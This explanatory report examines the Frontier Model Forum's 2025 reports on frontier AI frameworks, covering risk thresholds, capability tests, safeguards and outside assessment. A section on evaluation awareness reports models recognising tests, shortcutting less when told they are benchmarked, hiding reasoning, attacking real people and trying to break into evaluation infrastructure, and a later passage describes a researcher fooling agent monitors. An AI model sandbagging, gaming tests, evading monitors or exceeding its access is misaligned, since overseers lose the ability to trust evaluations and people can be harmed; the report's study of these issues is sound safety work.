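# The Frontier Model Forum's 2025 technical reports on frontier AI frameworks

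## What are the reports, and how were they produced?

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) is a non-profit that four AI companies founded in July 2023 to work on the safety and security of the most advanced AI models. Between April and August 2025 it published four technical reports on frontier AI frameworks, which are developers' policies for identifying, testing for and reducing extreme risks from such models. Extreme risks are those that could severely harm many people or cost tens of billions of dollars, for example through biological weapons or attacks on critical infrastructure. The companies whose practices the reports describe also fund the FMF and sit on its board, so the reports are first-hand accounts but not independent ones.

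The FMF published them in this order:

- *Frontier Capability Assessments* (22 April 2025), the capability report, on testing whether a model has dangerous abilities.
- *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (18 June 2025), the threshold report, on which risks belong in a framework and where developers draw their lines.
- *Frontier Mitigations* (30 June 2025), the mitigations report, on measures that reduce the risk from a model's dangerous capabilities.
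- *Third-Party Assessments* (4 August 2025), the third-party report, on examinations by people outside the developer.

### What a frontier AI framework is

A developer with a framework first asks whether a new model is capable enough that releasing it without extra safeguards could enable extreme harm. The FMF calls that level of ability an *enabling capability threshold*. The developer determines whether the model has reached it through a *frontier capability assessment*, a set of tests with analysis. If the model has, the developer adds mitigations and then asks whether the *residual risk*, the risk that remains with those measures in place, is low enough to release the model or train it further. The criterion for this decision is the *acceptable deployment threshold*.

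If tests show that a model can guide someone with a basic technical background through making a chemical weapon, the developer might train the model to refuse such requests, add a filter that blocks dangerous answers, and then ask testers to get around both. If the testers still get usable instructions, the safeguards are not good enough and the developer holds the model back. In the threshold report, the FMF calls this an "if-then" structure. It lets a developer put off heavy safeguards until a danger exists, while deciding in advance when they become necessary.

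The policies vary a little more than this description suggests. In the capability report, the FMF wrote that some frameworks list the safeguards a developer must have once a model reaches a threshold, while others call for a second assessment of overall risk. By June it was describing the pair of thresholds as typical of frameworks. The two accounts are compatible, because a fixed list of safeguards is one way to decide in advance what counts as safe enough, but some companies' documents may not have two labelled stages. The general scheme has still spread beyond the industry. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, defines frameworks in much the same way and cites an FMF publication for the definition.

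Frontier AI frameworks date from late 2023. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy that September, and METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published a primer on the approach the same month. OpenAI released the first version of its Preparedness Framework later that year. The UK Government called the idea "responsible capability scaling" in a paper on emerging safety processes. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies committed to writing and publishing frameworks. When the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) announced its series in April 2025, it counted 12 companies that had done so. METR listed the same 12 in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* in December 2025. Six of the 12 belong to the FMF.

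### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the FMF, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Those six were the members when the reports came out. The FMF's executive director, Chris Meserole, named the same six in his June 2026 testimony to a US House subcommittee, *The AI Security Landscape*.

The FMF's *Membership* page lists three conditions for joining. A company must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale. It must have a record on safety, including disclosed guidelines for evaluating and mitigating the risks of frontier models and review processes that may delay or suspend a release. It must also take part in the FMF's work and support it financially for at least three years. A company with no public policy on frontier risks could hardly meet the safety condition, which helps explain why the FMF could draw on a framework from every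 member.

Member fees pay for all this. The FMF's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* gives operating revenue of $2 million for the 2024 financial year and $3 million for 2025. Legally the FMF is a 501(c)(6) organisation, the US tax category for business leagues and trade associations, and it states that it does not lobby. Its operating board has one representative from each member, and most of them come from policy or governance:

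| Member | Representative's post |
|---|---|
| Amazon | Director, Amazon Web Services Global AI/ML |
| Anthropic | Head of Global Affairs |
| Google | Senior Director and Head of Frontier Policy and Public Affairs, Google DeepMind |
| Meta | Director, AI Policy and Governance |
| Microsoft | Vice President and Chief Responsible AI Officer |
| OpenAI | Head of National Security Policy |

Most of the FMF's board members have jobs representing their companies' positions to governments and the public, or administering their companies' internal rules. This does not establish who wrote the reports, and technical staff at the member firms may well have supplied most of the content.

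At its launch, the Frontier Model Forum promised to seek outside guidance by creating an advisory board with "a diversity of backgrounds and perspectives" (also reported by Fortune, 2023) and consulting civil society and governments. The FMF's current description of its governance mentions the executive director and the operating board, but no advisory board.

### The series and the documents around it

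The reports follow several shorter papers, which the FMF calls issue briefs. Between July 2024 and February 2025, it published briefs on good practice in safety evaluations, the components of a framework, the types of evaluation that developers run before release, and thresholds. The technical reports cover much of the same material at greater length. In its April 2025 announcement, the FMF said the series was meant to inform people about current practice and support efforts to develop standards for implementing frameworks. It argued that harmonising practice would clarify what counts as adequate safety and let outsiders compare companies' assurances.

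The FMF published the capability report in April under the series title *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*. It dropped "Safety" from the title for the threshold report in June, *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, though a margin note in that report still uses "frontier AI safety frameworks". The FMF did not explain the change in either report. It names the same six company policies as examples in both, so the new title did not signal a new subject.

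A fifth report, the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), followed on 13 February 2026. The earlier reports deal with frameworks in general, while this one applies the same sequence of thresholds, tests and safeguards to hacking alone. It also contains more direct advice. For example, the FMF says companies "should articulate clear kill chains", which means writing down each step an attacker must complete, to see where a model's help would matter most. To decide which models need scrutiny, the FMF suggests filtering first by the computing power used in training, then comparing each remaining model with a reference model to see whether its relevant abilities have materially changed.

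### Who wrote them

An FMF working group, the *Frontier AI Frameworks Workstream*, produced the series. The FMF says the group draws heavily on the expertise of member firms and external experts, and that its papers go through "careful review" before publication. The FMF does not identify the experts or the reviewers.

The FMF gives more detail about its written sources, at least in the capability report. Besides its members' own frameworks, it lists guidance from two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US AI Safety Institute. It also lists a Google paper on evaluating models for extreme risks, a RAND Corporation working paper on benchmarks of biological knowledge, two METR documents, and the recommendations of a California policy working group. A good part of the background therefore came from governments and independent researchers, though the list does not show which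 passages draw on which works.

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) seems to have consulted outside experts more for some reports than for others. In biology, the annual report describes regular meetings of a working group with internal and external biosafety experts, and *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), a May issue brief, is based on discussions among member firms and "the wider biosafety community". *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a February brief, also drew on experts outside the FMF. For the cyber report, the FMF cites only "expert discussions among FMF member firms". This narrower base matters because the cyber report contains some of the FMF's broadest claims about agreement.

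The capability, third-party and cyber reports all end by inviting researchers and organisations to get in touch with comments. The FMF's list of *Publications*, which runs to July 2026, includes no consultation draft, summary of comments received or revised edition for any of the five reports.

The reports' title pages have dates but no authors' names. The FMF's description of the workstream includes no rule for approving a text, and the threshold and third-party reports record no votes or dissents. An outsider cannot tell whether six companies approved every sentence, whether one of them objected to a passage and was overruled, or whether FMF staff wrote the drafts and the members only had a chance to correct them.

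### How to read the wording

The FMF seldom attributes a practice to a company by name, and so a good deal hangs on small words. The capability report has an example of each of the common forms:

- "Developers typically" take steps to prepare for an assessment, such as making sure that testers have access to the model and enough computing power. This is a claim about what most companies do, without a number behind it.
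- "Some developers" have begun to build dashboards that track a model's abilities in real time. The claim here is only that more than one company does so, and the FMF adds that this is not yet established practice.
- Developers "may" choose to separate the people who run assessments from the people who decide what to do about the results. The sentence would be true if no company did.

The reports also combine several qualifications in one sentence, as in the statement that "some developers may also at times choose to" write down their test plan before they begin. Writing the plan first helps keep developers from adjusting the criteria afterwards, but with so many qualifications, the sentence gives almost no information about how often they do it.

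The reports sometimes describe the same step as a requirement in one place and an option in another. In the mitigations and third-party reports, a model that crosses an enabling capability threshold "triggers mitigation and risk evaluation requirements". In the threshold report, developers whose model has crossed it "may introduce more extensive consideration" of the acceptable deployment threshold. Whether a given company treats the step as required depends on its own framework.

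Even the plainly descriptive passages cover more than current practice. The FMF says the mitigations report covers measures that members have "employed or researched" and the third-party report covers approaches "used or considered", so a technique's appearance in either is not evidence that any company uses it. The FMF also moves from describing practices to recommending them. Early in the capability report it calls its overview a snapshot of "current practices", but a few pages later it calls it a snapshot of "current and emerging best practices", which adds a judgement about quality. In the third-party report, the FMF says it is not offering "prescribed standards" because none exist yet, although the April announcement listed support for standards among the aims of the series. The FMF can consistently describe practice now and hope for a standard later, but the description then becomes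 a natural first draft of the standard, supplied by the companies that the standard would bind.

In the threshold report, the FMF writes that consensus is emerging on three kinds of risk that belong in a framework: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, advanced cyber threats, and advanced autonomous behaviour by AI systems. It reports that each member's framework covers at least two of the three. That is substantial overlap, but it falls short of agreement among all six companies on one list.

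The cyber report can be checked more closely, because the FMF printed company thresholds side by side. It finds agreement on two core danger points: a model that significantly helps people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and a system that can carry out an attack from start to finish without human help. The companies' thresholds match these only loosely. Amazon's concerns a "moderately skilled actor", someone with an undergraduate's understanding of offensive cyber operations. Anthropic's concerns the ability to enhance or automate sophisticated destructive attacks, whoever the attacker is. Google DeepMind's refers to "sufficient uplift" with high-impact attacks, where uplift is how much better people do with the model than with ordinary resources alone. It does not specify the attacker's skill either. Meta defines its thresholds by results, one of which is widespread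 economic damage from large-scale fraud and scams, which is in neither core scenario. The FMF points out that words like "significant" leave each developer to judge how much uplift is too much, which makes companies hard to compare.

"Member consensus" is a fair description of the outline of a framework. All six companies have published a framework, all six use tests for dangerous capabilities to inform decisions about safeguards, and by 2026 all six treated cyber attacks as a key risk. But on where to set thresholds, the reports are closer to a survey of six separate policies, and the FMF has not disclosed any process by which the members agreed on more than the outline.

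## How do the reports say a developer should decide that a model is dangerous?

Before testing anything, a developer has to decide which dangers to look for. In the threshold report, the Frontier Model Forum gives four marks of a risk that belongs in a frontier AI framework:

- **Heightened marginal risk.** The model adds to what people can already do, instead of being one more tool that works about as well as a search engine.
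- **Severity and scale.** The harm would be extreme in the sense given earlier, though developers share no numerical definition. For comparison, the FMF cites the UK's National Risk Register, which counts an event as catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or costs tens of billions of pounds.
- **Credibility.** A plausible path leads from the model to the harm. An unlikely harm can still qualify.
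- **Velocity and irreversibility.** The harm could come too quickly for anyone to respond, or nobody could undo it afterwards.

Of the FMF's three domains, CBRN and cyber threats meet these criteria more easily than advanced autonomous behaviour. The FMF calls the risks from autonomy "entirely novel" and says there are no established ways of assessing them, so the case for their credibility depends more on argument than on precedent. The autonomy domain also covers two different worries, that a model will pursue goals its developers never intended and that a model will automate AI research faster than anyone can govern it.

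The FMF cites as evidence of consensus that every member covers "two or more" domains, but this could be true even if no domain appeared in all six frameworks. METR's December 2025 comparison shows somewhat more overlap, since all six policies cover cyber attacks and at least biological and chemical weapons. The policies agree less on autonomy, a heading that covers different risks at different companies. Meta has no autonomy domain. Anthropic, Amazon and OpenAI list automated AI research or self-improvement, and only Google lists misalignment, a model acting against its developers' intentions, as a separate domain.

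Within each domain, the enabling capability threshold describes an ability, such as Meta's example of "PhD level proficiency in biology". The acceptable deployment threshold is vaguer, and in the clauses the FMF quotes it often depends on an adverb. OpenAI's safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and Amazon's must "appropriately mitigate" it. These thresholds take effect only if the developer notices that a model has reached the first one, and the capability report is about detecting this.

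### Three methods of assessment

The Frontier Model Forum describes three methods for deciding whether a model is dangerous. The more direct methods take more resources. A developer may exempt models trained with little computing power from all three, unless they specialise in a worrying area, as a model trained mainly on biological sequences does.

A *relative capability assessment* compares the new model with one that the developer has already assessed. It takes days and relies mostly on automated benchmarks, such as LAB-Bench (practical biology research tasks) or SWE-bench (real software problems). The developer can clear the new model if it is weaker in every respect than a model already judged safe without safeguards, or if it is about as capable as a model that particular safeguards made safe and will have the same safeguards.

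The FMF acknowledges that benchmarks often connect only indirectly to real harm, that developers seldom check whether a benchmark measures what they think it measures, and that a test no longer distinguishes between the top models once they all score nearly full marks. Comparison with safe earlier models also cannot show that a new model is safe if it outperforms all of them. The FMF would accept a modest improvement if the model is still far from a threshold, but it warns that near one, a small gain in score could be a meaningful step towards danger.

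In a *bottleneck assessment*, experts identify a barrier that stops most would-be attackers, such as the need for hands-on laboratory skill, and the developer tests whether the model helps people overcome it. The model passes if it lacks at least one of the necessary abilities, because the barrier would then remain even if everyone had the model. Developers often use expert performance for comparison. If a novice with the model still does much worse than a PhD-level virologist on the key tasks, the barrier probably remains. For a model near a threshold, the assessment takes from a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if a result needs follow-up.

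All of this depends on the experts having picked the right bottleneck. In the FMF's example, a model fails a test of devising novel biological threats but could still help an attacker in ways that nobody tested. A model might also fail today and pass in six months with better tools, or two models might together provide what each lacks, with one supplying ideas and the other the practical detail. Measuring models against experts also assumes, as the FMF openly states, that people well below expert level could not do unacceptable harm.

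A *threat simulation assessment* simulates a large part of an attack instead of relying on a single bottleneck. Novices might attempt a harmless task similar to making a pathogen, some with the model and some with only ordinary online resources. For cyber attacks, the model might have to find and exploit unknown flaws in test software without human guidance. The model passes if it is ineffective in these realistic conditions, or if the results imply only a small increase in risk.

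The FMF gives no duration for threat simulations. It calls them "extremely resource intensive" and suggests that developers might run them periodically to gauge the general level of risk, then apply the results to representative models. The simulations can overstate the danger because the organisers give participants a goal, a laboratory and materials, which removes obstacles that a real attacker would face. They can also understate it, since a small trial can miss a real effect.

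### What a small trial can show

In a hypothetical threat simulation, a developer randomly divides 40 novices into two groups of 20 and gives one group access to the model. Four novices succeed at the task without the model, and seven succeed with it. The success rates are 20% and 35%, so the measured uplift is 15 percentage points.

The standard error, which measures how far chance alone would typically move that difference, is

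√(0.20 × 0.80 / 20 + 0.35 × 0.65 / 20) ≈ 0.139, or 13.9 points.

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about −12 to +42 points.

The interval includes zero, so the trial does not show that the model helps. But it also includes an uplift of 40 points, which would triple the success rate from 20% to 60%. A developer could truthfully announce "no statistically significant uplift" even though the trial had not ruled out an effect this large. The FMF warns against reading too much into negative results.

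More participants would narrow the interval. The organisers would need roughly 135 people in each group to detect a true difference of this size four times out of five. With 200 in each and the same success rates, the interval would run from about 6 to 24 points, which would be strong evidence that the model helps. The developer would still have to decide whether that much help is too much. The FMF suggests combining uplift with estimates of how many people might attempt an attack, how likely they are to try and how often they would succeed in real conditions. It adds that researchers have no agreed method for doing so.

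### Conducting the tests fairly

A low score means little unless the testers drew out the model's full ability, a process called *elicitation*. The FMF's norm is for testers to try about as hard as a realistic adversary would. That includes careful prompting, more time for the model to reason, and scaffolding, which is software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. Since users keep finding new techniques after a release, the FMF also advises either leaving a margin for improvement or treating the result as valid only for a limited time.

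Another norm is to keep a *low-refusal model* for testing, a version with weaker safety restrictions and perhaps extra training in the dangerous skill. When an ordinary model refuses a question about pathogens, testers can't tell whether it could have answered, and an attacker may well be able to get around the refusal.

The FMF says that most frontier developers keep their assessment teams separate from the teams that build the models. It is more guarded in its support for preregistration, which means writing down the test plan in advance. It says this may sometimes be undesirable because testers often discover flaws in an experiment only while running it. That justifies letting testers change the plan, but they can still record the original. In the invented trial, a developer with no written criterion could call 15 points either a warning or noise once it had seen the result.

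Reporting rules could deal with this without forbidding changes. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) proposes a standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmark results, developed in consultation with 23 experts. It asks developers to state which results would rule a capability in or out, how uncertain the scores are, what would have falsified their conclusions and whether they preregistered those conditions. The authors criticize developers for frequently omitting basic details of method from their published model reports.

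### Dangerous compared with what?

Measuring uplift or marginal risk requires a baseline, and the Forum's members do not agree on which one to use. A developer can compare every later model with the world as it was on a fixed date, such as in 2023. Or it can measure the risk that a model adds to what is already possible today, including with rival models.

The second approach allows what the FMF calls "risk creep". Suppose each of five releases adds 10% to the risk that existed just before it. Together they raise risk by 61% (1.1⁵ ≈ 1.61), yet a developer that tolerates an increase of up to 15% over current risk would approve all five. If the developer applied the same limit to the original level of risk, it would reject the second release, which brings the total increase to 21%.

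A fixed baseline therefore means the same thing over time, and companies cannot use one another's releases to justify the next one. The FMF objects that a fixed baseline could put a developer at a disadvantage if its competitors accept weaker safeguards, and that it ignores changes in the threat that have nothing to do with AI. The first objection is partly commercial, but it also concerns safety, because if careful companies fall behind, careless ones will lead development.

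The argument for using marginal risk is that it measures what a decision would change. If anyone can download an equally capable model, holding back another one prevents little harm and withholds real benefits. The drawback is that a single irresponsible release changes the baseline for every developer.

The members' clauses, as the FMF quoted them in June 2025 and METR excerpted them in December, look like this:

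| Member | Point of comparison | If rivals have weaker safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | "other publicly available research or existing tools" | No clause quoted |
| Anthropic | Fixed at 2023, for risk before mitigations | May reconsider its safeguards, but stays more conservative than the rival and presses for regulation |
| Google | A world without generative AI, for CBRN (METR) | Adoption of its protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones |
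| Meta | Existing tools and resources, including other frontier models | No clause quoted |
| Microsoft | Currently available tools and information, including open-weights models | No clause quoted |
| OpenAI | Tools available in 2021, for biological and chemical threats (METR) | May adjust its safeguards, but says so publicly and stays more protective than the rival |

The FMF classifies OpenAI's policy under marginal risk and does not mention its 2021 baseline. METR's excerpt makes the choice between a fixed baseline and marginal risk look less stark than the FMF made it sound, because OpenAI uses a fixed baseline to decide whether a model is dangerous and considers its rivals when deciding which safeguards to require. Anthropic's policy at the time worked in much the same way, but its escape clause could apply sooner. It applied if a rival was on track to pass a threshold imminently, whereas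 OpenAI's requires a verified release. Google's quoted clauses contain no promise to stay ahead of the competition.

Some of these texts have since changed. By December 2025, Google had replaced version 2.0 of its framework, which the FMF linked in April, with version 3.0. Google's baseline in the table comes from version 3.0, but its clause on rivals is the one the FMF quoted in June, which predates the revision. OpenAI's framework was still at version 2 in December. Anthropic (2026) announced a rewritten policy, version 3.0, in February 2026. By July the policy had reached version 3.4, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

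Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, acknowledged in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it moved away from "hard commitments", but said the company had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers did not keep similar ones. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, called the result "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". He also noted that Anthropic's new periodic risk reports are meant to cover models that pose a high absolute risk but add little marginal risk. If risk creep occurs, readers should at least learn how high total risk has climbed. The Centre for the Governance of AI, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, preferred candour about constraints to promises that nobody would keep, but worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

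The FMF suggests that developers commit to standards at least as strict as the field's current baseline, and share enough about their safeguards for others to check them. This would expose a single company that fell behind, but would do little if every company relaxed its standards together.

### When the model recognises the test

All three methods assume that the model is trying to do well on the tests. In April 2025 the FMF wrote that autonomous *sandbagging*, when a model deliberately does badly on a test without anyone telling it to, did "not yet appear to be a significant risk". But it expected that future systems might recognise evaluations and behave deceptively as a result.

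Models soon showed signs of recognising that they were being tested. On 2 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), in 96% of runs in one test a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought.

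The 96% figure measures suspicion. For a capability test to give false reassurance, the model would also have to act on that suspicion by performing worse. A model that thinks it is being tested might instead try harder, or carry on as before. Its suspicion might also be wrong. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined an incident in which Mythos 5, during an AISI cyber evaluation, tried to attack real people who had no part in the test. In simulated re-runs, the model often reasoned on invalid grounds that its targets were simulated.

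There is evidence that models sometimes behave differently when they think they are being tested. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discussed an internal Anthropic measure of how often a model treats an audit as a test and lets that influence a substantive choice. The rate was 43% for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema complains that Anthropic said little about which way the choices shifted, or how far.

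In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line telling Claude Fable 5.2 that its task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The share of runs in which the model took an illicit shortcut fell from 34% to 7%, while for the earlier Fable 5.1 it fell only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative. If the result holds up, tests of conduct may make such a model look better behaved than it is, but the finding concerns honesty and does not show that the model would hide what it knows about virology. Cheating can also inflate a capability score. In July 2026 AISI described a model that was given a cyber task made impossible by a configuration error. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the evaluation infrastructure.

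These findings mostly concern recognition and conduct, so they do not refute the FMF's sentence about sandbagging. Anthropic still argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that those capabilities are stronger, and evaluation awareness more common, than the company believes.

One of the FMF's proposed countermeasures, analysing the model's reasoning, now looks less reliable. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* notes that much of what researchers know about sandbagging comes from reading reasoning traces. But in AISI's tests, as 凤凰网 reported them, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes without writing down any working, compared with a limit of about six minutes for earlier models. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content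 out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The FMF's other proposal, cross-checking a model's answers, does not depend on readable reasoning. In 2025 the FMF reported only that "some developers" were beginning to use such measures. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, as Apollo Research (2026) summarises it, requires elicitation methods that minimise the risk of strategic underperformance.

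### The missing pass mark

At the end of the capability report, the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that it has given no detailed guidance on when capabilities become "concerning enough to warrant additional safeguards or constraints". It leaves that to future work, which it says must weigh evidence together with value judgements about acceptable risk. In the threshold report, published two months later, the Forum gave names and examples for the thresholds but still did not set an acceptable level of risk, which it left to public discussion.

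Companies find it hard to apply even their own thresholds. Anthropic reported that after two and a half years under its own policy, it still had difficulty determining when models cross its thresholds, according to *Anthropic Revises AI Safety Policy with Risk Reports*. By August 2026 it had updated two of these thresholds, for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Neither FMF report gives a figure that a developer could compare with a trial result such as 15 points of uplift.

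## What safeguards and outside checks do the reports endorse?

Once a model has crossed an enabling capability threshold, its developer has to make it safer or hold it back. In its mitigations report, the Frontier Model Forum sorts the ways of making a model safer into five kinds. It says developers typically combine several because each has weaknesses, but it does not say which combination would be enough for which danger.

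### Five kinds of safeguard

*Capability limitation* is meant to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model, for example by removing documents about weapons development from its training data. But much of this knowledge is also useful. Removing all data on pathogens, for instance, would make the model much worse for medical research, including vaccine development. A model can also infer dangerous information from material that looks harmless. Researchers are trying to delete specific knowledge after training, but the FMF warns that the deletion may not last. It says developers currently rely more on safeguards that operate after release.

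*Behavioural alignment* leaves the knowledge in place but trains the model not to use it harmfully, for instance by showing it many examples of refusals. If developers overdo the training, the model starts to refuse ordinary medical questions. The FMF admits that the field has no reliable way to measure how well this training works. A model might learn an unintended goal and behave well only to avoid being changed.

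*Detection and intervention* uses separate software to monitor the model's inputs and outputs and to block or report what looks dangerous. One example is Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, filters trained on written rules about permitted and forbidden content. According to the FMF, human testers spent thousands of hours attacking them without finding a single technique that would defeat them generally. A stricter filter catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests. Filters also add cost and delay, and keeping records for later analysis raises privacy concerns.

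*Access control* limits who can use the model and what the model can reach. For example, a developer might let verified medical researchers use a version with fewer restrictions on discussing pathogens. Most of the drawbacks the FMF lists affect users, such as inconvenience for legitimate researchers and intrusive identity checks. The FMF is fairly confident about *sandboxing*, which means running a model in an isolated environment with limited access to networks and files. It says sandboxing can limit the harm a model can do even if other safeguards fail.

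*Support for wider defences* means helping other people protect themselves. A developer might support better screening of synthetic DNA orders, so that suppliers notice when someone tries to buy a dangerous sequence. The developer doesn't control whether suppliers use it. The developer also has to share enough about a threat to help defenders without instructing attackers.

The mitigations report leaves out organisational security, risk governance and safety culture. This partly reflects how the Frontier Model Forum divided up the work, since it had already published a separate brief on security in July 2024. The omission still limits what readers can conclude from the list of safeguards. Someone who stole a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, could run it without the developer's filters or identity checks. Governance determines who may switch a safeguard off and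 who can stop a release when the tests are inconclusive.

Many of the measures also assume that the developer itself runs the model. The FMF says practices may differ for models whose weights anyone can download, and it leaves best practice for such releases to future work.

### Checking that the safeguards work

The Frontier Model Forum recommends testing safeguards both individually and together. Separate tests can reveal which component is weak, but not how much protection the components provide as a set.

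Suppose a developer has two filters, and each misses 10% of attacks. If their failures are independent, 1% of attacks get past both (0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01). If they fail on exactly the same attacks, the second filter adds nothing and 10% get through. Testing each filter separately would show the same 10% miss rate in both cases.

Real filters probably fall in between. If the second filter misses half of what the first one misses, 5% of attacks get through. Two filters are likely to miss some of the same attacks when developers build both from the same model or train them on similar data. The FMF notes that a filter can be another copy of the model it monitors.

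Testers should also have at least the means an adversary would have. The FMF reports that "many developers" follow this norm, for example by letting testers send more requests than ordinary users can. Extra attempts make testers much more likely to find a weakness. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, a tester with five attempts will succeed at least once about 5% of the time, and one with 100 attempts about 63% of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Testers limited to five attempts would usually report that the safeguards had held.

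The FMF says only "some developers" and outside researchers have begun to explore estimating residual risk. They combine test results with expert estimates of how many adversaries there are, how capable they are and how long they would keep trying. They can then vary the assumptions to see which ones change the estimate most. The estimate also takes into account the security of the surrounding infrastructure, which the mitigations report otherwise excludes.

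Some developers have also begun to write down their whole argument for a model's safety, including the evidence and assumptions. The FMF cites Anthropic's report on its safeguards for Claude 4, which explained why the company considered the residual risk low enough and what had to remain true for the safeguards to keep working. Critics can then dispute specific assumptions. But these documents are usually written by the developer's own staff, and the FMF acknowledges that organisational bias may give internal safety teams blind spots.

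### What outsiders are asked to do

In the third-party report, the Frontier Model Forum describes three functions for outside assessors, each with its own needs for access:

| Function | What the assessor does | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | Repeats the developer's tests, reviews their design, or checks the reasoning that led from results to a decision | Test designs, results, scoring rules and decision criteria; a nearly identical model if repeating tests |
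| Robustness | Tests the model with the assessor's own methods, or tries to defeat its safeguards | A representative model and existing documentation; for attacks on safeguards, a model with representative safeguards and a list of known weaknesses |
| Supplementation | Adds expertise or staff to the developer's own testing | Enough context to understand the system, under confidentiality and security rules |

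Confirmation can reveal that a test measured the wrong thing, such as general knowledge of microbiology instead of bioweapons ability. But a reviewer who only reads documents won't see errors that appear when the test runs, and the documents may describe how a safeguard should work rather than how it actually works. Robustness assessments can find dangers that the developer did not think to look for.

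Supplementation is hardly an outside check. The FMF says it is more about designing specialised tests or adding capacity than about evaluating safety claims. A company that hired virologists to write its test questions could truthfully report outside involvement even if no outsider had examined its conclusions.

Outside review has led to changes at one Forum member. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes a review of its work on gpt-oss, a model with downloadable weights. OpenAI had retrained the model for harmful tasks to estimate the worst that a malicious user could achieve. It judged that few outsiders had the infrastructure to repeat the experiment, so it asked assessors to review the methods and results instead. OpenAI then changed its procedure, published a list of the recommendations it had adopted, and explained why it rejected the others.

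The third-party report leaves developers a lot of discretion. It describes outside assessment "where appropriate" without saying when it is appropriate or who decides. It also suggests that limited confirmation may be enough for a model far from a threshold. But a developer would normally estimate that distance using its own tests, which are what an assessor would be checking. If those tests missed a danger, the model would also get less outside scrutiny.

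The FMF adds that outside assessments "complement – but do not replace" internal processes. This seems reasonable, since a company's own staff know its systems best and can work on them all year. The FMF also says that assessors should give developers useful recommendations, but it proposes no procedure for resolving a disagreement between them over whether a model is safe to release.

Assessors should also receive "only the minimum information necessary". Limiting access in this way is normal security practice, but an assessor may not know in advance what the task requires, or that a relevant document exists. The FMF is also more tentative about giving outsiders a version of the model with weaker safety restrictions than about developers using one. It treats such a version as a normal part of testing in the capability report, but says in the third-party report that access to one "may potentially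 be helpful".

The FMF uses the term "third-party" flexibly. It says that open-ended assessments, in which assessors choose their own methods, can also involve internal staff who are "sufficiently independent" of the teams that test the model and build its safeguards. Such staff may well find mistakes and are easier to trust with secrets, but they have the same employer as the people they are checking.

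Established auditing terms might have removed some of this ambiguity. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledged that other industries already have standards for verification, validation and accreditation, and said it planned to publish a follow-up showing how its three functions relate to them. Its publications page listed no such document in September 2026. The nearest item was a September 2025 comment on a US government outline for a testing and verification standard.

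### How much access, and on whose terms?

Outside researchers have asked for much more. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, define an audit as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. Auditors would have "deep, secure access to non-public information". According to Altiorem's summary, *Frontier AI auditing*, they want continuous monitoring and assessment of the organisation itself. Their audits would therefore cover the governance and security practices that the mitigations report leaves out. Their proposal is limited by its focus on closed-weight models and developed Western countries.

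Deeper access can change what an assessor finds. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes two findings that depended on seeing from the inside how Anthropic monitors its AI agents. A researcher who spent weeks at the company testing the monitoring software posed as a misbehaving model and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But METR concluded that a real model would find this very hard, because the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming.

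Developers have good reasons to be careful about outside assessments. An assessor may need a version of the model that will answer dangerous questions, and anyone who breaks into the assessor's systems might get it too. METR reported in its *Updates* in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its infrastructure, though METR believes they reached no sensitive information. Companies also want to protect their training methods from competitors. The FMF says that few organisations can do this work rigorously and securely, which makes it harder to promise an outside assessment for every important model.

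These reasons justify secure rooms, confidentiality agreements and checks on who gets in, but they don't obviously justify letting a developer decide what an assessor may conclude in public. OpenAI requires assessors to sign non-disclosure agreements and reviews their publications before approving them. It says this is to protect confidential information and ensure factual accuracy, but the contract excerpts it published are broader. One requires written approval before any publication, without limiting the grounds for refusal, and counts the assessor's own work as confidential. Another, more permissive excerpt lets researchers publish non-commercial work based on publicly released models, and most confidentiality duties under it expire after two years.

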